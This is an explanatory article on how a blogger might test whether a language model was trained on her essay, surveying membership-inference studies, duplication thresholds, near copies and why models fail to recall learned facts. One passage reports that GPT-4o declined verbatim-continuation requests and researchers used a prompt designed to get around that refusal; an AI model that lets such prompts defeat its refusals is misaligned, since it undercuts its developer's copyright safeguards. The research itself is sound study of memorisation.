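The sixth step matters because a model can give different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At zero the model always picks the most probable next token, and at one it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If the correct detail has a 10% chance of appearing in an answer at temperature one, a single run at temperature zero will probably miss it. In 50 runs at temperature one, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. But 50 runs also give a wild guess 50 chances to be right, so the blogger has to count how often the correct answer appears and compare that with the same number of runs on the controls.

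If she has only the app, she can follow most of the same steps by using the settings described above, starting a new chat for each question and keeping a copy of every answer. She should avoid saving a temporary ChatGPT chat, because saving it turns it into a regular chat, which ChatGPT's memory may then use.

### Four ways to ask

Suppose the essay is called "The Clock on the Landing" and contains this passage:

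> My grandfather's clock lost four minutes a week, and he put it right every Sunday before lunch. When Pettifer opened the case, he offered to cure it. I told him to leave it alone.

An open question gives the model the fewest clues. The blogger could ask, "In the essay 'The Clock on the Landing', which fault did the author decide not to repair?" This reveals the title and that she left a fault alone. The model could easily guess "It ran slow", since many old clocks do, but "It lost four minutes a week" would be much harder to guess, so the answer key should require the number.

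She could instead remove a name and ask the model to fill it in: "When [MASK] opened the case, he offered to cure it." The model gets the rest of the passage and has to supply "Pettifer". An unusual surname works best, and it must not appear elsewhere in the supplied text. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt telling the model that it has seen the passage in its training data and must guess even if it is unsure. This prevents the model from declining to answer, but it also makes the model guess on texts that were not used in its training.

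A continuation test supplies the beginning of the text and asks for the rest. Given "My grandfather's clock lost four minutes a week, and he", the model would have to write something close to "put it right every Sunday before lunch". A guess is very unlikely to match a long passage word for word, but a model that had learned the essay's argument without its wording would fail the test. Models also refuse this type of test most often. Janicki and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini declined the original form of the request and offered a summary instead, so they had to use a prompt designed to get around the refusal.

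In the fourth form, the tester shows the model the true passage among three paraphrases and asks which one is word for word from the essay. One of the paraphrases might begin, "Each week the clock fell four minutes behind, and on Sundays my grandfather corrected it before we ate." The model only has to recognise the passage. Picking at random gives the right answer 25% of the time, but a model can do much better without having seen the text in training, because the human version may stand out if a language model wrote the paraphrases. Janicki and colleagues used an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, to write theirs and did not test that model, since it might recognise its own phrasing.

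### Texts to compare the essay with

The blogger can't interpret her result without knowing how often the model guesses correctly, so she needs negative controls, which are texts the developer can't have used. Her own unpublished essays are a good choice if they are about as long as the clock essay, cover similar subjects and have titles that reveal about as much. She must also never have shared them in a chat that a developer may train on. If the model correctly answers six out of ten questions about the clock essay and five out of ten about the unpublished essays, the six correct answers are little evidence that it was trained on the clock essay.

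Janicki and colleagues' results show how badly a test without such controls can mislead. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet passages from scientific papers, each alongside three paraphrases, and had it pick the original. Random picking would be right 25% of the time. The model was right 91.8% of the time for papers from late 2020, which its training data probably included, but also 82.3% of the time for papers published between November 2024 and April 2025, after its release.

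Another option is to put the same questions to a model released before the essay existed. This tests how easily those exact questions can be guessed, which a test on other essays can't do. But older models tend to be worse at guessing. On the same recent papers, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the true passage only 26.0% of the time, barely above chance. A blogger who used it to estimate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of lucky guesses would have gotten a figure that was far too low.

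She also needs positive controls, texts that the developer is known to have used, to check that the test can succeed at all. If the model fails on them too, she can't conclude anything about training from its failure on the clock essay. For a model with public training data, she can pick blog posts from the data. For a commercial model, she can be nearly sure only of famous texts, which appear in the data many times. Success with a famous text shows that the procedure works on easy cases, but not that it would detect a blog post that appears only once.

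A famous text can also be exempt from the rules that block the essay. Fable 5.1's system prompt allows the model to reproduce poems first published before 1929. If the blogger tested with a Shakespeare sonnet, the app might continue the sonnet perfectly and then refuse to continue her essay. She could easily take this to mean that the essay was not in the training data. A better positive control would be a recent article that the developer is known to have licensed.

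### How well tests based only on text work

The most encouraging results come from a refined continuation test by Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*. They gave a model the first half of a text and had it write the second half 50 times, or 100 times for books. They then measured how much of the true second half each attempt reproduced:

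coverage = (tokens of the true second half that lie in a matching run of at least L tokens) / (all tokens of the true second half)

A matching run is a sequence of consecutive tokens from the true ending that also appears in the model's attempt. In the clock essay, suppose the true ending is "put it right every Sunday before lunch" and the model writes "wound it every Sunday before lunch". If each word counts as a token and L is three, the matching run is "every Sunday before lunch", which covers four of the seven words in the true ending, so the coverage is 4/7, or 0.57. The word "it" also appears in both, but a one-word run is too short to count.

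Each text then gets one score, such as the highest coverage in any attempt. The highest is a sensible choice if a model rarely reproduces an unseen text by accident, because a single close match then suggests that the model was trained on the text. In trials on books with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method worked best when the model received half of the text and the temperature was close to one. More attempts also improved the results.

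Hallinan and colleagues compared their method with the paraphrase test on several collections. The scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is guessing.

| Texts compared | Model | Coverage | Paraphrase test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous books and books from after 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and from after March 2024 | GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles | GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.51 |
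| Old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles | LLaMA 65B | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Used and unused fine-tuning examples | TÜLU 65B | 0.85 | 0.45 |

The score for books is high, but the books used in training were famous ones that many websites quote, and the unused books were new. The two Wikipedia comparisons for GPT-4o show how much such differences can matter. The AUC was 0.83 when the old and new articles were about different subjects, but only 0.55 when Hallinan and colleagues compared old and later versions of the same articles' summaries. GPT-4o's greater knowledge of older subjects probably accounts for much of the higher score. The 0.55 may be slightly too low, though, because a later version can keep sentences from the old one that the model has memorized.

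Hallinan and colleagues conclude that this kind of test works less well on newer models such as GPT-4o. Their matched Wikipedia comparison supports this, with scores of 0.64 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and 0.55 for GPT-4o. But in the unmatched comparison the score was higher for GPT-4o (0.83) than for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (0.65), so the trend depends on which texts are used.

TÜLU, a family of open models, comes closest to a proper positive control, because its developers published the examples they used for fine-tuning. Coverage separated these from unused examples fairly well, though part of the difference could come from the unused examples being from other collections. The paraphrase test scored below 0.5 on the same texts. Since it could not detect texts that had definitely been used, a negative result from it would not show that TÜLU's developers had left a text out. Hallinan and colleagues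 suspect the test scored poorly because weaker models are bad at multiple-choice questions.

Janicki and colleagues compared text-only tests on the same material. They took one passage of roughly 500 characters from each of about 100 papers from late 2020 and about 100 from after the models' cutoffs, avoiding introductions because they often contain widely known information. They also used about 200 Wikipedia articles in versions from December 2020 and April 2025. They ran three existing tests on six models (the missing name, the continuation and the choice among paraphrases). They also ran a new test, in which the model ranks the true passage, a paraphrase and an unrelated passage by how likely each is to appear in the named work.

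The AUCs reported in this comparison ranged from 0.419 to 0.568, with the highest for GPT-4o in the ranking test on scientific papers. Even that result is weak, because with about 100 papers in each group, chance alone could move a score by several hundredths. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on the papers show the problem most clearly.

| Test | Positive results, 2020 papers | Positive results, new papers |
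|---|---|---|
| Missing name | 64.3% | 60.4% |
| Choice among paraphrases | 91.8% | 82.3% |
| Ranking | 46.9% | 34.4% |
| Continuation | 0% | 0% |

These tests may work slightly better than the AUCs suggest. Janicki and colleagues assumed that the developers had used the 2020 papers, but could not check. If a test flagged 40% of used papers and 20% of unused ones, its AUC would be 0.60. But if the developer had used only half of the 2020 papers, the measured AUC would be 0.55. The continuation test was also very strict. A result counted as positive only if the model's text shared a sequence of at least 20 tokens with a true ending of about 37, and almost none did. GPT-4o's average shared sequence was slightly longer for the 2020 papers, at 8 tokens against 6.

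The gap between older and newer papers was clearest when Janicki and colleagues removed every name from a passage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled in 45.8% of the names correctly for the 2020 papers and 36.2% for the new ones, and all six models did better on the older papers. The researchers consider this their strongest evidence of memorisation. However, a paper from 2025 may name people and methods that were little known when the models were trained, so the older papers might have been easier even if no developer had trained a model on them.

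Neither study tested a model newer than 2024. Current models may retain more of their training text, but they are also better at inferring a missing name or identifying the human version of a passage. Tests based on a model's word probabilities use more information, but many commercial models do not provide these probabilities.

Asking about more passages would help, but a 2,000-word essay has only about 24. If the true rates for the missing-name test were the 64.3% and 60.4% measured for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, telling them apart with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate would take about 1,900 passages of each kind.

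## How many copies of a text does a model need before it can recall it?

Recall tests work much better on famous books than on research papers, probably in large part because the books appear many times in the training data. The clock essay may appear only once. A text's duplication count is the number of times it or a near copy appears in that data.

### Why one copy is rarely enough

Models are trained on data in batches. For the Pythia models, a batch is about two million tokens, so an essay of 2,700 tokens would make up about one part in 740. The training program adjusts the weights to make the whole batch more probable, and the essay has only a small effect on that adjustment. Any of the many thousands of later adjustments can make the essay's wording less probable again.

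Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, measured this tug-of-war. They used the model's loss on a text, which is the logarithm of its perplexity and so is lower when the model predicts the text better. Each adjustment changes the loss by

change in loss = −(sensitivity) × (size of the adjustment) × (alignment)

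Sensitivity is how strongly changes in the weights affect the loss on this text. Alignment runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if the adjustment improves the model's predictions of the text, negative if it worsens them, and zero if it has no effect.

The researchers followed 128 short sequences through the training of several Pythia models. The finished models could complete half of them word for word. In the model with one billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), memorised sequences with more than five copies had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with the adjustments they caused, compared with about 0.18 for sequences the model had not memorised. But the rest of the training data counteracted the often-repeated sequences, so later batches gradually weakened what each copy had added, and the next copy restored it.

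Some sequences with five copies or fewer survived anyway because the other adjustments had almost no effect on them. Eichin and colleagues chose these sequences because the model had memorised them, so the result shows that a rare text can last, but not how often this happens. Some apparent cases may not be memories. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that what looks like memorisation after a single exposure is often a template or common pattern that the model can reconstruct.

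### The Hubble experiment

In ordinary training data, the effect of repetition is hard to separate from the effects of a text's other qualities. A model may complete a sentence because the sentence appeared 200 times or because it is easy to guess. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by randomly choosing how many times each text would appear.

The researchers trained eight models in matched pairs. Both models in a pair learned from the same web text, but one also had extra texts inserted into its data. The models had either 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on either 100 or 500 billion tokens. The extra texts included 1,000-character passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chats and exam questions. Each text of most kinds was inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer different counts for the smaller collections. To keep these counts accurate,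 the researchers first removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the extra texts. Counting every copy, the extra texts made up only 0.08% of the 100-billion-token corpus and 0.016% of the 500-billion-token corpus.

Wei and colleagues then tried four methods of membership inference, which all score a text using the probabilities the model assigns to its words. The table shows the highest AUC among the four for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. The unused texts are those randomly assigned zero copies.

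| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.571 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.620 | 0.686 | 0.731 |
| 16 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.943 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With one copy, the test is barely better than guessing, and part of that small advantage is luck, because the same test scored 0.517 on the same book passages for the matched model, which had not trained on any of them. With 64 copies, the test almost perfectly separates passages the model trained on from those it didn't.

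If the scores of used and unused passages follow bell curves of equal width, and the blogger accepts a false positive rate of 5%, the test would flag about 7% of the book passages with one copy, 11% of those with four and 35% of those with sixteen. These figures give a rough idea of how often the test would detect her essay.

A model needs more copies of a text to recall it word for word than to assign it a higher probability. Wei and colleagues gave the models the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether they continued with exactly the next 100. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a passage clearly raised its probability, but exact continuations did not become more common until sixteen copies.

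A single copy can have a measurable effect. When Wei and colleagues inserted test questions and their answers into the training data just once, the models trained on 100 billion tokens became more accurate on three sets of questions. However, the researchers aimed for more than 1,000 examples with one copy each, and an average effect across so many examples can't be used to tell whether a model was trained on one particular essay.

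### Corpus size, model size and timing

The same number of copies has less effect in a larger training set, which Wei and colleagues call dilution. Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens is the same rate as 80 copies in 500 billion. When the number of copies was equal, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion on nearly every measure.

Larger models need fewer copies. For the book passages, the best AUC with 16 copies was 0.605 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.813 for the 8-billion-parameter model, both trained on 500 billion tokens. The smaller model needed 64 copies to reach 0.825. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in code. Extra exposure led to near-verbatim copying of only 0.3% to 1.0% of samples, and the effect was up to 50% weaker in a smaller model trained on the same data.

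To test the effect of timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more models, each with 1 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens and inserted the extra texts only during one half or one quarter of training. Text that appeared only in the first quarter was not memorised by the end, even when there were 256 copies. The model's predictions of the passages with 256 copies improved until the last copy and then got worse. When all the copies appeared in the last quarter, the finished model had memorised more than a model trained with the copies spread throughout.

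One hint in the other direction comes from *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on two open Swiss models. Book passages from the first 9 trillion tokens of training seemed to be remembered better than passages from the next 3 trillion. But the two sets of passages may also have differed in complexity, so timing may not be the cause.

The blogger cannot find out when during training a developer's model processed her essay. If the developer also chose it for mid-training, which comes later, a recall test would probably have a better chance of succeeding.

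### A name is a weak clue

Tests with the Hubble biographies show that a model's recall depends heavily on the question. Each biography gave an invented person's nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and a long identification code. Wei and colleagues asked the model for one of these facts, giving it either most of the biography or only the person's name.

The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was right almost every time after training on sixteen copies of a biography, provided the prompt contained most of that biography. Its accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the name. The difference was clearest for the identification code, which the model could write out when given the preceding text. Given only the name, it continued with a generic statement.

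The blogger's open question resembles the name-only test, while her missing-name question is closer to the stronger test. She should also ask about several details, because Wei and colleagues found that a model can memorise one fact from a document and not another. They recovered email addresses easily in every format they tried, but found occupations unusually hard to recover.

In another run, Wei and colleagues replaced the repeated biographies with paraphrases containing the same facts. When the prompt included everything except one fact, and the model had to choose that fact from a list, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 100% to 89%. But when the prompt gave only a name, the same model did better after many paraphrases than after many exact copies. Paraphrasing did not help with exam questions, where models trained on paraphrases did no better than chance on the originals.

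Models did even worse on the chats. Each participant had played an invented person based on a short description, or persona, such as a blonde dancer who dislikes country music. The training data contained the conversations and random usernames, but not the personas. When a chat had appeared 64 times, the best model could match a persona to the right username out of ten 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Given the username and ten personas, it did barely better than chance. A model can therefore store a conversation in its weights and still be unable to describe the person behind a username.

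### How much repetition produces a recitation

A continuation test requires a model to recall more than a single fact. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained three models on 83 billion tokens that included long book passages, controlling how many times each passage appeared, with 500 passages at each count. They gave the models the first 50 tokens of each passage and measured the longest exact continuation. The number of passages that reached this length is in brackets.

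| Copies | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | None | 50 tokens (2) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

With fewer than eight copies of a passage, no model recited more than 50 tokens. With 128 copies, the largest model recited 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words) from each of about half the passages, while the smallest recited a long stretch of only one.

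These figures are for prompts taken from the beginning of a passage. Recall dropped sharply when the prompt started even slightly later, so the blogger should include the opening of her essay in a continuation test. She should also copy it exactly. In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) inserted, deleted, replaced and shuffled tokens in the prompts for sequences that Pythia had memorised, and the match with the true continuation fell by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

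The threshold also depends on the training method. Some developers cut out the middle of a text and train the model to fill it in, while others train it only to continue from left to right. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compared the two methods on 3-billion-parameter models, using book excerpts that appeared 1 to 128 times. Both models needed substantial repetition. The fill-in-the-middle model recited less at low counts but slightly more at the highest, at least for short stretches of text. Across all counts, even the left-to-right model could reproduce only about 1% of the 32-token stretches tested, although a stretch counted as reproducible if the model had just a 0.1% chance of producing it.

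Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, report that 94% of the sequences memorised by a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model appeared at least once in every 5 million training examples. Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens in chunks of roughly 2,000, so that rate amounts to about 30 appearances over the full training run.

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) picked training documents at random and did not choose how often each appeared, so their paper, *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, comes closer than the evidence above to showing how well a model would recall an ordinary document like the blogger's. They gave each of three open models the first 50 tokens of 1,000 documents, generated ten continuations per document and searched the training data for every continuation. Only 0.14% to 0.52% of the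 continuations were at least 50 tokens long and matched a training document in full. With ordinary sentences as prompts, the share was at most 0.03%.

### What near copies add

Reposts often differ slightly from the original, since a site may fix a typo, drop a sentence or insert a link. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much such altered copies contribute to memorization. They further trained four small models on data containing artificial 100-token sequences and altered versions of them, then checked how well a membership test could detect the originals. They compared the results with the effect of exact copies to express each altered copy's contribution as a fraction of an exact copy's.

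A near copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced had 60 to 65% of the effect of an exact copy, so two of them had more effect than one exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, a near copy still had 13 to 19% of the effect. Inserting text reduced the effect less than replacing tokens did. In one model, a copy with ten random tokens inserted after every twenty had 70% of the effect of an exact copy.

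Shilov and colleagues also counted the near copies left in SlimPajama, a training dataset that its makers had already deduplicated by document. A sequence with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 copies that differed in about 10% of their tokens. If each near copy has 0.6 times the effect of an exact copy and the effects add up, those 3,000 have the same effect as 1,800 exact copies.

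The effect came mostly from shared wording. Replacing words with others that kept the meaning helped only slightly more than replacing them with unrelated ones. In the Hubble biographies, paraphrases did help the larger model answer from a name alone, but those questions tested memory for facts, whereas Shilov and colleagues tested memory for an exact sequence. A summary of the clock essay in someone else's words might therefore help a model explain the argument without helping it continue the text.

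Texts with the same meaning, such as translations, may also count as copies. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) found in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that such texts act increasingly like exact duplicates in training as models become more capable.

### From these models to commercial ones

Hubble's largest model trained on 500 billion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's training text has more than 10 trillion, at least 20 times Hubble's total. If recall depended only on the number of copies relative to the size of the training data, an essay would need at least 320 copies in GPT-6 Astra's data to be recalled as well as one with 16 copies in Hubble's.

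That figure is probably too high, because commercial models are likely to be much larger than 8 billion parameters, and larger models need fewer copies. Hubble can't show how far one effect cancels the other. The amount of repeated text left in training data may also be growing. According to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), developers are now running short of pretraining data, which makes repeated text more likely to stay in.

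The Apertus models come closer in scale, with 8 and 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Their developers planted book passages up to 128 times, and neither model recited them any better than unrelated text. But they had trained the models with Goldfish Loss, which skips some tokens so that the model never learns a complete passage. It is therefore unclear whether Goldfish Loss prevented recall or the passages were too diluted by the other training text.

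The models closely reproduced only 22 of the 10,672 planted passages. All 22 came from works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution, which also appear all over the web. Goldfish Loss uses the preceding 50 tokens to choose which tokens to skip during training. It therefore skips different tokens in a web copy with different line breaks, so the model can learn from one copy what it missed in another.

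Barmina and colleagues' largest model, OLMo 3 32B, was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, and they report no such complication for it. It also rarely recited a random document. Commercial models can therefore probably recall widely copied text far more easily than text that appears once, but the Hubble thresholds of 16 or 64 copies should not be applied to them.

### A blog post, a much-quoted essay and a private chat

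An ordinary blog post has perhaps one to four copies after deduplication, such as the original and a few reposts that the filters missed. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, argue that text seen fewer than four times poses little risk of word-for-word reproduction. Hubble's results, which come from a corpus far smaller than a commercial one, support this. If the clock essay has this few copies, a continuation test will probably fail even if the developer trained on the essay.

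Now suppose the essay became popular and 40 other sites reposted it, each with about 10% of the words changed. If all the reposts survived deduplication, they would count as about 24 exact copies by Shilov and colleagues' measure. A membership test would then have a good chance of detecting the essay in a model like Hubble's largest, but the outcome is much harder to predict for a commercial model.

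Some parts of a text are usually quoted more than others. If 200 sites quote the sentence about Pettifer and none quote the paragraph after it, the sentence has over 200 copies and the paragraph may have only one. The blogger should test both. Reviews and debates about the essay also repeat its ideas in different words, so the model is more likely to correctly answer an open question about the essay's argument.

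A private chat is usually the hardest case. The writer may have pasted in a draft once, or several revisions that count as near copies. If the developer used the chats late in training, the model would have less subsequent training in which to forget them. But *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) includes an experiment on emails from the energy company Enron, in which the sequences that the models memorised shared more long runs of words with other emails than the sequences they did not memorise. Many of those emails had the same headers, disclaimers and forwarded text. A sentence that someone wrote only once, in a private chat, lacks that repetition. Giving the model the opening of her draft would be a better test of recall than asking it what she had told it.

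## Why might a model fail to answer questions about text it learned?

A model can store a passage in its weights and still be unable to answer a question about it. In the Hubble experiment, a model could produce an invented person's identification code when given the text that preceded it, but not when given only the person's name. If the same happened with the clock essay, the model would answer the blogger's question wrongly even though the developer had trained it on the essay.

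### Facts that are stored but not recalled

Calderon and colleagues measured how common this is. They built a dataset called WikiProfile by having a language model write ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Two of the ten questions supply the article's text up to Paterson's name. One asks the model to continue the sentence, and the other asks it to name the bassist. Four more questions omit this text. Two ask for the bassist, in different wordings, and two ask which band he formed. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those four.

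Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking switched off and eight times with it on. (Thinking means that the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers.) A grader model marked the answers, and each question q received a grade:

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A fact counts as encoded if, with thinking off, g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of the two questions with the lead-in. It counts as known if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four open questions without the lead-in. The table gives the percentage of facts in each category for five of the models.

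| Model | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known | Neither encoded nor known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts but could not recall about 26% of them without thinking. For GPT-5, the figures were 95% and 34%. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without it. Greater size mostly helped the Gemma models encode facts. The largest left far fewer facts unencoded than the smallest, but it had more facts that it had encoded and could not recall.

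Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as "encoded" after one success but as "known" only after four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the four questions, only 66% of the facts would count as known. The blogger's test is less strict. GPT-5 passed both forward questions (the ones that ask for the bassist) for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so a tester who asked only those questions would have missed about one encoded fact in six.

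### Why rare facts fare worst

Calderon and colleagues used page views to separate popular facts from rare ones. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. The gap in recall was much larger. Without thinking, the model recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking improved recall of the rare facts more, which roughly halved the gap.

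Even the least visited Wikipedia page probably has far more copies in the training data than a typical blog post, so it doesn't follow that a leading model has probably encoded the clock essay too. Wikipedia is one of the sources that developers most want, the Pile contained three copies of it, and many other sites repost its articles. A model that can't answer questions about a blog post may have stored nothing from it.

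A small experiment in *mimeo* (Kassis, 2026) suggests how well models answer questions about less repeated material. Kassis wrote 20 questions about positions that well-known experts, including the AI researchers Andrej Karpathy and Richard Sutton, had taken in a single talk, essay or other record. Without access to the sources, Claude Sonnet 5 answered at most 10 correctly. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether those records were in the training data, so the model may have missed questions because it never stored the answers or because it couldn't recall them. Many other people discuss these experts' views, so a model would probably score lower on questions about a private blogger.

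### Text learned in one wording

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed that a model can memorise a text almost perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about it. They invented 100,000 people and generated one six-sentence biography for each, always giving the facts in the same order: birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer, place of work. After training on these biographies, a small model predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time. The researchers then trained it on questions and answers about half of the people and asked it the same questions about the other half. It answered 9.7% correctly overall and did best on birth dates, at 33%, which always came directly after the name in the biographies.

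To find out why a model could not answer questions about biographies it had learned, researchers trained a simple classifier to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. The classifier identified the person's employer almost 100% of the time at the last word before the employer's name, but only about 2% of the time before that. The model had learned which employer came after those sentences in the biography, but it had not connected the employer with the person's name, so it could not answer a question that gave only the name.

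When each person had five biographies with different wordings and sentence orders, the share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 96.6%. The classifier could now read nearly every fact as soon as the name had appeared.

Commercial models are unlikely to fail this badly because their training data is far more varied. In the same experiments, including several biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one. When the researchers mixed questions into the training data from the start, accuracy reached 86.6% even with one biography per person.

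Still, a personal essay is much like the single biographies. It states each thing once, in one order, and the author writes "I", so her name may appear only at the top of the page. Repeating the full name in every sentence was one of the changes that helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) similarly concludes that citation counts are only a rough guide to what large models know of researchers' work, and that the number of documents stating a fact together with the researcher's name matters more.

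### Questions that run backwards

The order of words in a sentence also limits what a model can recall. Training a model on the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" makes the title more probable after the name, but it doesn't make the name more probable after the title, because the model never has to predict the name from the title.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts that each linked a name to a description, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. They then gave it the description and asked for the name. The largest model was right 96.7% of the time when the training sentences had put the description first, but never when they had put the name first. In the latter case, the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

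Real facts show a similar pattern. When Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name a celebrity's parent, it succeeded 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33% of the parent-child pairs, even with ten attempts at each. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked for her son.

More training data does not stop models from failing on questions that reverse the order in which they learned a fact. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. Their models did far better on reversed questions when also trained on text with its word order reversed but names kept intact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*,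 found that models given ordinary next-token training score close to 0% on reversed questions about new facts. When they also hid parts of each sentence and trained the model to restore them, Gemma 3 4B answered 45% of the reversed questions about fictional celebrities. If the hidden part never included the name, accuracy fell to zero. Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions of a fact separately.

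Calderon and colleagues found a weaker effect. GPT-5 passed the reversed questions for 74% of the Wikipedia facts it had encoded and the forward questions for 82.9%, and letting the model think first cut that gap from nine points to two. On multiple-choice questions, none of the 13 models did clearly worse in reverse. One likely reason is that many Wikipedia facts appear in both orders in the training data, whereas Berglund and Coda-Forno tested facts that the models had seen in only one order.

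The clock essay is closer to the invented facts because its title comes before Pettifer's name. The question "Who offers to cure the clock in 'The Clock on the Landing'?" follows that order, while "Which essay has a man named Pettifer who offers to cure a clock?" reverses it. A model could easily fail the second question after learning the essay well enough to answer the first.

### Recognising an answer without producing it

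A model may also be able to use a fact in one type of question but not in another. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tracked 230 simple facts, such as the capitals of countries, through the training of two open models. They tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice, and true-or-false statements. In about half of the cases, a fact that a model could use in one format did not soon work in a second format the model had mastered, as it should have if the model kept one central record of each fact. Facts that a model could produce usually carried over to the other formats, but facts it could only recognise often did not.

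Elhelo and colleagues also looked for the parts of a model used for each format. In one set of tests on countries' official languages, they switched off a small group of components tied to one fact in one format. Accuracy on that fact in that format fell by 29 to 89%, while accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%.

Rewording a question without changing its format seems to matter much less. Calderon and colleagues compared formal and conversational versions of their questions in 104 tests and found no significant difference. The blogger would therefore gain more by adding a multiple-choice question than by trying ten phrasings of an open-ended one.

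Recognising a correct answer is also easier to learn than producing it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught 150 invented facts to eight open models from four families. All the models learned to judge whether a stated answer was correct before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. A model could similarly lose the ability to answer questions about a text it saw early in training, yet still recognise some correct answers.

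Davidson and colleagues found a similar progression in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using facts that people write about to different degrees, from stock prices to lottery numbers. The models could neither produce nor recognise facts with very little coverage, could recognise but not produce those with somewhat more, and could do both for those with a lot. Facts from a little-read blog post may well have so little coverage that a model would fail a recognition question too.

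If the blogger has revised her essay, a yes-or-no question about it can mislead her. After Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, models produced the new answer but confirmed both the old and new answers as correct. A model might likewise confirm both the old and new endings of her essay.

Sometimes a model can answer a question correctly once it is given the start of the answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, started each model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers were at least two tokens long. A random first token lowered accuracy, so the improvement did not come merely from supplying a first token.

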